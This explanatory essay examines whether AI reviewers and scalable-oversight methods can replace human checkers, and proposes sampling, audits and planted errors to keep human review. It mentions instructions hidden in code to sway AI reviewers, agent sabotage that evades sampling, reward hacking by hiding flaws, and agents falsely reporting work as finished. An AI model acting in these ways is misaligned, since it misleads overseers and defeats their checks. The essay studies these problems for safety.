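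A person may be a more independent second checker than another model. Human reviewers' misses and Opus 5's have a correlation of about 0.17, calculated from the bugs in the test by Yang and colleagues. Comparing this with the correlations between models is rough, because those come from other tasks and Yang and colleagues fixed the share of bugs in their test that people had missed. Still, the result fits their finding that people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at spotting severe bugs.

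Reviewers often fail together because they rely on the same misleading or incomplete information. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models endorsed a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions for an AI reviewer in the code. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence.

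Two models can also agree on something that is true but doesn't apply. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude both told an author that Java 25, not Java 21, was the latest long-term support version. Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so both models may have judged an older file by a newer release, though the paper treats their claim as an invention.

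Sometimes the information a checker needs isn't in the code. Of Dong's 110 defective programs, the first three groups of models missed 57 in every reading. Two models that later classified these 57 agreed that in 44 of them, the instructions didn't specify what the program should do in the case that failed. A different model can't solve that problem, because somebody has to say what they wanted the program to do.

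### What a proof checker guarantees

The case for replacing human checkers is strongest in mathematics, because software can check a proof without judgement. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

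Checking a proof with Lean's kernel avoids the main weaknesses of AI reviewers. The kernel checks the thousandth page as strictly as the first, and the author's misconceptions can't sway it because it only applies fixed rules. The remaining technical risks are fairly small. The kernel could contain a bug, or the author could add an unproved assumption, but Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

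Suppose an AI company posted 700 mathematics manuscripts by a new model, 300 of them with proof code that a computer can check. Suppose that the next day it withdrew three of the other 400 because of a sign error.

People would still have to check the 400 manuscripts that came without such code. If each one took a specialist 20 hours, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's working time. The three withdrawals would be weak evidence of how many errors those manuscripts contained, because they would reflect only errors that somebody had found within a day.

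A proof checker would catch a sign error in the middle of an argument, because the next step would no longer follow. It wouldn't catch one in the statement of the theorem if the altered theorem were provable. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant.

A small difference in a definition can make a correct proof useless. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wanted to prove that a shop never sells more than it has could write "stock minus orders is never below zero". With natural numbers, Lean would accept a proof of this even for a shop with three items and five orders.

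Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. A mathematician might read a page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument. But she needs to know the field well enough to notice a wrong definition. She also has to compare the formal theorem with the manuscript's English version, since the kernel checks only the formal proof. People also have to decide whether the result is new or interesting.

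The same method works for software, but the statement to be proved is harder to write. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list, and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the team also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a hospital's booking system, and people would discover many of them only when a patient or a nurse complained.

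### Which checks can pass to machines

People can hand over a check completely once they have written down what counts as correct in a form that a machine can test. They can do this for proofs, formatting rules, tests of agreed behaviour and checks that a report's numbers match their source. Dong tried checking numbers against their source in scientific reports. A simple program flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of another 25 in which the report and the files contained the same false result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, so AI judgement can catch errors that a mechanical check misses even when that check works as intended.

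An AI that takes over checking has to run the checks itself rather than only read about them. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), a language model judged whether pull requests contained evidence of suitable testing. Its verdicts seemed to depend partly on how the pull request's author had presented the change, and they matched human labels in only 4–60% of cases, depending on the kind of testing. The two human raters also agreed poorly with each other, so this kind of evidence may be hard for anyone to judge.

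By contrast, running tests can help an agent correct itself. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 coding tasks in a row, each building on the last, the agents produced fully working code in 51% of cases. This rose to 59% when agents that failed a task's hidden tests were told only that something was wrong and given one attempt to fix it.

AI can also take over most of the search for ordinary bugs in small changes where the fault is visible in the code. Premise 4 is weakest here, because current agents find many bugs that human reviewers missed, and adding a person is often not worthwhile. Nobody has yet shown that AI reviewers let through no more errors than people do when most changes are sound and the reviewer must decide which to merge.

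The premise is more plausible for large changes, for private code that depends on knowledge of the project, and for errors that would have serious consequences. It is most plausible where nobody has written down what the software should do. In the earlier refund example, a reviewer who had talked to the customer might know about the missing limit, while an AI reviewer with only the code and its description could at best guess.

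Somebody also has to decide which changes a person should see. Monperrus would have agents pass on the changes they are unsure about and those above a set level of risk. Relying on agents to flag their own uncertainty is unreliable, because agents in Cuadron and Gupta's tests regularly reported wrong work as finished. A fixed rule, such as sending every change to the payment system to a person, doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

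## What scalable oversight assumes about its human judges

A rule that requires a person to review every change to the payment system works only if the reviewer has enough time and skill to judge the changes. According to Premise 5, AI oversight depends on such people. Research on scalable oversight is a good test of this premise, because researchers in the field have spent a decade looking for ways to oversee AI with less human effort.

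### The cleaning robot

Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) using a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's owner would spend a few hours inspecting the office after each cleaning and say how happy she was with it. But training takes far too many cleanings for that, so developers have to rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from visible dirt may hide the mess under the rug.

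Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few long inspections with many easily collected signals. A cleaning robot would see its true score for only a small share of cleanings, and it might be able to request an inspection when it would learn the most from one. It would also learn from the inspections when the easily collected signals were reliable. Hiding dirt would then no longer benefit the robot, because a clean-looking floor would no longer predict a happy owner.

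In this account, human time is scarce by definition, but the owner's skill is never questioned. Her considered opinion is the standard the robot has to meet, so she only needs enough time to form one.

### Three proposals from 2018

Two years later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed methods for tasks that are too hard for an unaided person to judge.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer the easier ones, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns from the combined answers, which lets it handle slightly harder pieces in the next round. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person only has to work through a sample of the questions.

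Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Learning how to split the puzzles took tens of thousands of examples, while learning to solve them directly took tens of millions. At a minute each, 30,000 examples would take a person 500 hours, and 30 million would take 500,000 hours. But a hand-written program played the person's part, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

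*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI agents argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them told her the most useful truths. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below about a million. One agent, Alice, gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they continue in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

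Each debate needs one verdict, and training an AI that acts in the world takes one debate per action. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict people's verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. Once trained, the agents can answer without debating.

Later work suggested that debate could take even less effort, at least in theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced the computing an honest debater needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) then showed how little the judge has to read. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs only 23 bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which step Bob means and three more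 to check its result against its two inputs. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

This proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never gets a step wrong. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than time. A person judging a dispute about a security flaw has to read prose and understand the system it describes, and could spend all afternoon on one disputed step. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that people might not be good enough judges. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. The only experiment Irving and colleagues reported in full used a simple image classifier as the judge.

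The third method, recursive reward modelling, comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). A person evaluates finished work with help from AI agents trained in earlier rounds. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that she can rate the novel without reading all of it. Her ratings train a reward model to predict how she would rate other work. The reward model then scores most of what the new agent produces, and her share of the evaluation shrinks with each round.

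Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They leave open whether people could give enough feedback on a realistic budget, and whether small mistakes by early AI helpers would grow in later rounds of training. The human judge also has to split the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. For example, if an agent is being trained to write a novel and nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, the training gives it no incentive to write one that does.

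### Five assumptions about the judge

All these methods need enough judges, each with enough time. The judges must be competent to tell good work from bad in whatever they review, and independent, so that the AI doesn't steer their verdicts. When they object, somebody must correct or stop the AI.

| Assumption | What relaxes it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough judges | Models that predict human judgements, in all three methods | Provide examples to train and test those models |
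| Enough time | All three methods | Make the judgements that remain |
| Competence | All three, by making each judgement easier | Split questions sensibly, follow a disputed step, or use a helper's summary well |
| Independence | Debate, partly, because an opponent gains by exposing a lie | Notice when all the AI help is misleading |
| Being heeded | None of them | Act on the verdict |

Most of the savings in human time come from the predictive models. They work well in training, where an AI can learn from a sample of judgements, but less well when each action matters. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 code changes and a company trains an agent on their verdicts. The company can't tell from those verdicts whether the agent's next change contains a security flaw. A predictive model can score that change, but this is another AI check, and it may miss the same flaws as the agent.

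Amplification and recursive reward modelling also make it harder for judges to stay independent, because judges see much of the work through an AI's answers and summaries. Some judges may give up their independence voluntarily. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

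In training, a judge's verdict takes effect automatically because it becomes the reward that shapes the AI. Outside training, a manager can overrule a reviewer who objects to a release, however good the reviewer's method of judging is.

### Minutes per action

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification proposal, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that researchers neglect the shortage of human time because they focus on actions nobody could understand. He expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people, so reviewers could probably understand any single action given enough time.

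Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time for 10,000 actions, or six minutes for each. If it doubles the hours to 2,000 but the number of actions grows tenfold to 100,000, reviewers have 1.2 minutes per action, barely enough to read a short description. Keeping six minutes per action would take 10,000 hours. With 2,000 hours, the company could instead check one action in five for six minutes and leave the rest unread.

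Shlegeris points out that if more capable models learn more from each judgement, developers might do better to train them with far fewer, more careful judgements. The original 1,000 hours could cover 1,000 one-hour judgements instead of 10,000 six-minute ones, and the extra time could let judges find subtler faults.

He also separates throughput, how many judgements people can make, from latency, how long each one takes to arrive. A company with enough reviewers in total can still have agents waiting overnight for approval. This kind of delay led newspapers to skip editing online stories.

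Comparing two AI models also takes more judgements than one might expect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for tests in which people choose the better of two answers:

number of judgements ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is how far the better model's win rate exceeds one half. If people prefer its answers 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 judgements. The constant 2.63 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. Lee's theory supports dividing by δ², but not the exact value of the constant. The rule also leaves out ties, so a real test would need more judgements.

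At six minutes each, 731 judgements take 73 hours. If the better model wins only 51% of the time, the test needs 26,300 judgements, or 2,630 hours, which exceeds the company's enlarged budget. Close comparisons are common. Lee found that the win rate was between 40% and 60% for 17.6% of the chatbot pairs with at least 200 judgements, and for 41% of comparisons between models that write code.

Adding judges to such a test can reduce random error, but it can't correct a mistake that most judges make. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a larger test will only make the wrong result look more certain.

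### When judges know what the AI thinks

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on which the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 75%. Everyone could chat with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not help overall, but it did help when the model's own answer was wrong. In another experiment, people checked the model's long answers by researching online, and half of them got research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

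Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, possibly because harder questions led to longer chats. But participants could have done well just by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they do.

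Researchers at Google DeepMind had better results when they gave people only the cases the AI was unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters judged 75.1% correctly, and a majority vote of several raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

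That is about 30 more correct verdicts. Rating those 280 sentences five or six times each would take roughly 60 to 110 hours, depending on which round of the experiment the raters' speed is taken from, so each extra correct verdict took about two to four hours. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure it.

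The kind of help raters got made a large difference. When they saw only the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged. This is to be expected, since a rater who sees a verdict can agree with it without reading the evidence.

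In a later round with the same pool of raters, the evidence no longer helped. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. Practice probably explains much of the improvement in unaided accuracy, though better raters may also have been more likely to come back.

A larger follow-up found the same trouble with AI help on tasks closer to AI safety. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including possible deception by an AI and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or worked through smaller tasks into which Gemini had divided the question. These are the results by majority vote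 of three raters:

| | Unaided | With Sonnet's possible answers | With Gemini's smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Right on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected far fewer of its mistakes. They were right on about 280 of the items it got wrong, compared with about 500 for unaided raters. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, reviewers are there largely to catch the AI's mistakes, and the result suggests that AI help could make them much worse at this even if their average accuracy holds steady or rises.

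Gemini's smaller tasks resemble the subtasks in amplification, but people did little of the work. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its suggestions.

Human judges working alone could have added a lot to Sonnet's accuracy. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have been right on 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of automating that choice, but on average even the best did slightly worse than simply using the more accurate of the two. The potential gain was larger than it would be in most work, because the researchers picked tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes.

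### Where judges come from

All three experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where anyone can sign up for paid studies. This counts against one part of premise 5. Researchers found evaluators without hiring copy editors, software testers or code reviewers, and the raters at Google DeepMind improved, which suggests that practice can make ordinary people considerably better at a narrow task. Losing professional checkers would therefore do little harm to this kind of oversight.

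But checking a sentence against search results is much simpler than judging a change to the code that trains an AI. Judging such a change takes years of experience, and the people who have it mostly write and review code for a living. The premise is much stronger for this kind of judging.

Another way to depend less on skilled judges is to have AI models settle more of their disagreements themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each changed its answer if the other's evidence persuaded it. A weaker judge then reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The judges were AI models, so human judges might benefit more or less.

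When the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so her own ability hardly matters. This saves skilled human time, but she does almost nothing to catch the error when both models give the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable, though an overseer is often trying to find out whether they are.

### Judgements that experts dispute

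*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that some tasks would remain hard to judge even with plenty of skilled reviewers. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear test of success and on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognize a bus even though nobody can define exactly what makes something a bus.

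The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a safety test proves. Developers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so they test it in artificial situations and have to judge whether it would behave the same way in real ones. They also have to combine many such results, and tests can share flaws just as AI reviewers can. Three reassuring tests may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and developers may have no data on how far the tests' errors overlap.

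More time doesn't necessarily fix human judges' mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists had decades to think about the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and most still believed in it. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a company that wrongly concludes its AI is safe may not get a second chance. Training can make matters worse, because an AI that learns from human approval gets better at avoiding the mistakes people notice. The mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.

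Splitting the work into smaller judgements may not help either. A judge could assess each of the three tests correctly and still be far too confident when she combines them. According to the paper, debate and recursive reward modelling may fail in this way because neither has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and much of the checking that AI companies need is more clear-cut than a final safety assessment. But it does limit what we can conclude from premise 5, because a company that kept every code reviewer it ever had might still lack anyone who could make these judgements reliably.

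### Review inside AI laboratories

Developers already train AI on human judgements, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in its regular work. They found a good deal of evidence that people at these companies are checking less of what AI produces.

In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. But that person can approve the result without understanding how Claude got there, so the figure doesn't show how much real checking takes place.

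Some employees say openly that they read little. Besides Daniel Selsam's remark that he barely looks at raw code, Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

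These remarks come from a few people, and employees whose habits have changed the most may be the most likely to post about the change. Someone who doesn't read code can also check it in other ways, such as by running experiments to see whether the results make sense. But the remarks fit the companies' descriptions of where they are heading. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI. He places Anthropic on the third step, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them itself.

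Managing by exception saves a lot of human time, but if another copy of the same model picks the exceptions, the human judge never sees the errors that both copies miss. Oversight then loses independence as well as coverage, which can happen even at a company with excellent engineers.

Most of the people who could judge this work are the engineers and researchers who used to write it, so premise 5 holds best inside the laboratories. Selsam worries that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work, and this could happen even if they all keep their jobs.

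Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much of their research AI has taken over. OpenAI also reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. An intervention shows that someone noticed a problem, but that person may have reacted to a failed run without looking at the code. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company has proposed a level at which any of these measures would trigger limits on AI's role. An engineer who saw human review slipping could therefore report it, but would have no agreed limit to cite.

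## Ways to keep human checking capacity

An AI company could set itself such a limit, for example by pausing releases when reviewers find too many errors. Other remedies would also help to stop oversight from weakening, and they deal with different failures:

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People can't check everything, so nobody knows how many errors escape | Check a random sample | Reviewers' time, for checks that catch few errors themselves |
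| People approve AI's work without understanding it | Have outside experts question them | Scarce experts' time |
| Reviewers miss errors because errors are rare | Plant known errors, rotate reviewers | Extra work and more false alarms |
| A company saves money by skipping checks that protect other people | Legal duties and liability | Compliance work, and checks done for show |
| Output grows faster than reviewers' time | Slow production | Useful work that comes later or never |

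### Checking a random sample

A company that can't review every change can pick some at random, check them properly and estimate the error rate of the rest. If reviewers check 400 changes and find errors in 20, the best estimate for all the changes is 5%, and the true figure probably lies between about 3% and 8%. The choice has to be random, because developers who volunteer their best work would make the error rate look too low.

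A smaller sample can show whether there is a serious problem at all. If a share *f* of changes is faulty, the chance that *n* random changes are all sound is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The number of checks that finds at least one faulty change with probability *D* is therefore:

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With *f* at 5% and *D* at 90%, this gives 44.9, so reviewers need 45 checks. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the first three rows below, and the same formula gives the other two:

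| Share faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

These numbers barely depend on how much the company produces. Forty-five checks work about as well for 600,000 changes as for 6,000, so a fixed number of reviewers can monitor the error rate even as output grows many times over. In the invented company with six reviewers, 45 half-hour checks would take 22.5 of the 150 hours available each week and leave the rest for the riskiest changes.

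But a random sample shows roughly how common errors are without catching many of them, and it is much better at finding a widespread problem than a single rare one. If an AI agent sabotaged one change in 10,000, a random sample of 45 changes would have less than a 0.5% chance of including it. Reviewers would need to check 9,000 changes to have a 90% chance of including it.

The formula also assumes that a check finds every fault. If checks find only 60% of faults, a true error rate of 5% appears as 3%, and reviewers need 76 checks instead of 45.

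### Letting AI rate everything first

AI ratings can make an estimate from a small human sample more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which AI rates every item and people rate a random sample. Suppose AI marks 4% of 2,000 changes as faulty. People then check 100 of the changes at random and find eight faulty, but the AI had marked only five of those 100. The AI's figure was three percentage points too low in the sample, so adding three points to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 7% for all the changes.

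A bad AI rater makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the items people rate are chosen at random. Researchers more commonly compare human and AI ratings on a small set of items, find that they agree well enough and then let the AI rate alone, which is riskier. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 aspects they rated.

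Kim's variance formula, rearranged, gives the number of human ratings needed:

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − *R*²)]

Here *N* is the number of AI ratings, and *n*\* is the number of human ratings the study would need without AI. *R*² measures how well the AI's ratings predict people's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings without AI needs only 65 if it has 2,000 AI ratings and an *R*² of 0.7. Even with unlimited AI ratings, it would need 60.

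The saving is much smaller when people are looking for rare faults. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and the AI marks 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. The *R*² of its marks is only about 0.15, so people would still have to rate 173 changes instead of 200.

People can also rate more of the items that AI predicts badly. Kim gives an example with 500 easy items (*R*² of 0.8) and 500 hard ones (0.3). The best split needs 94 human ratings, 33 of easy items and 61 of hard ones. An even split needs about 101, and concentrating on the easy items by mistake could take 195.

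The design needs a pilot to estimate *R*², and a pilot that overestimates it would leave the study with too few human ratings. The design also treats human ratings as the truth. If reviewers overlook 40% of faults, the result estimates the number they would notice, which is lower than the actual number.

The AI rater's thoroughness can change too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts by looking up figures in company accounts. About 30% of the drafts contained an error, but when the experimenters told the reviewer that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A company should therefore keep comparing AI ratings with new human ones, particularly after it changes the model or the model's instructions.

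### Comprehension audits

Sampling can also test whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did most of the work.

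The auditors study the code, results and records before telling the team they have chosen its work. The meeting follows at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram, and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions they made, and to be familiar with the findings. They don't have to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry generally understands.

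A team passes if, for each important point, at least one member can answer adequately. A gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it, while a single critical gap fails the team. After a failure, the company must pause work on the contribution and every release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal.

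Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours (about 45 per audit), plus 150 hours of the company's staff time. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but the auditors need to know as much as the company's own specialists, and few independent people do.

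Bodkin and colleagues concede that if every team passed the pilot, it could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy. Including a few people who had deliberately not read their agents' work would help to distinguish the two. Even a demanding audit wouldn't establish that the work was right, because the proposed grading doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. A team could therefore pass by giving a good explanation of a badly designed safety test.

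Random audits are also unlikely to find an isolated failure. If one contribution in 1,000 contained a dangerous misunderstanding, 22 random audits would have about a 2% chance of finding it. Auditors can improve those odds by selecting some of the work based on risk. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

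### Planted errors

Airports routinely test their screeners by inserting stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. When a screener spots one, the system tells them it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

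The 88% figure doesn't measure whether planted images help screeners catch real weapons, but laboratory experiments suggest that they might. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more Ts when the experimenters added displays with known targets and showed students the answers afterwards, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a second experiment with two targets, the planted displays helped most with the target they showed more often, so planting one kind of error may do little to help people catch other kinds.

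*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Forcing people to slow down didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only planting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses, but it also increased false alarms.

Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. Volunteers looked for simulated tumours, with either two volunteers examining each image or one examining it and using the time saved to examine additional images with planted tumours. In the more realistic of the two experiments, volunteers who were also shown planted tumours found more of the other tumours but raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe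 recommended against a clinical trial. A missed flaw in a change to a payment system does far more harm than a false alarm, so catching more flaws there could justify more false alarms.

Suppose a code reviewer sees 100 changes a week, two of which contain real errors. Adding five changes with planted errors would raise the share of faulty changes she sees from 2% to about 7%, and would add two and a half hours to her week if each takes half an hour to review. The company would also have to make sure nobody released a planted error.

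Planted errors can also measure how much a check catches, and this second use may matter more. If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The company can use this rate to correct the result of its random sample. If reviewers find errors in 3% of the sampled changes, the true rate is probably nearer 5%.

Planting errors works only if they resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate 600 of the airport's planted images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic, often because the weapon lay where no attacker would put it. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons.

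Planted errors should also include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A test that planted only wrong statements would have hidden this weakness. Once people know about it, they could check for omissions themselves.

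A good test of checking needs sound work as well as defects, so that it can measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects, but 11 of the 65 came from objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised earlier, so those 11 were probably easier to catch than new ones.

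### Rotation and limits on load

To counter reviewers' growing leniency towards AI agents, Yu and colleagues propose limiting how many of the agents' changes any one person reviews. They also suggest a second look when somebody approves many changes in a row. They haven't tested either idea.

In their data, people who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, about nine or ten percentage points each. The groups were small, but if the pattern is real, moving a reviewer from one agent to another won't help much, and a spell of other work might help more. Rotation also has a drawback, since the programmers at Microsoft took longer to review unfamiliar files and gave shallower feedback on them. A team could reduce this problem by rotating reviews among people who already know the code.

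The evidence for limiting how long people work without a break is weaker than one might expect. Some rules require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women. The experts found as large a share of cancers late in a session of 200 cases as at the start, although most would have needed more than two hours to read them all. By the end, they also worked about a quarter faster, and the share of women they called back for more tests had fallen from 4.7% to 3.2%.

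By contrast, *Effects of the Interaction Between Time-on-Task and Task Load on Response Lapses* found that lapses in a laboratory task increased after 90 minutes, especially when the task was demanding. The mammogram readers could set their own pace and breaks, which may explain the difference, but code reviewers with a growing queue often can't. A limit on how many changes each person reviews may therefore protect attention better than a limit on hours, though nobody has compared the two in code review.

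### Legal duties to check

The law can preserve a check that a company would otherwise drop, as it does with financial audits. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

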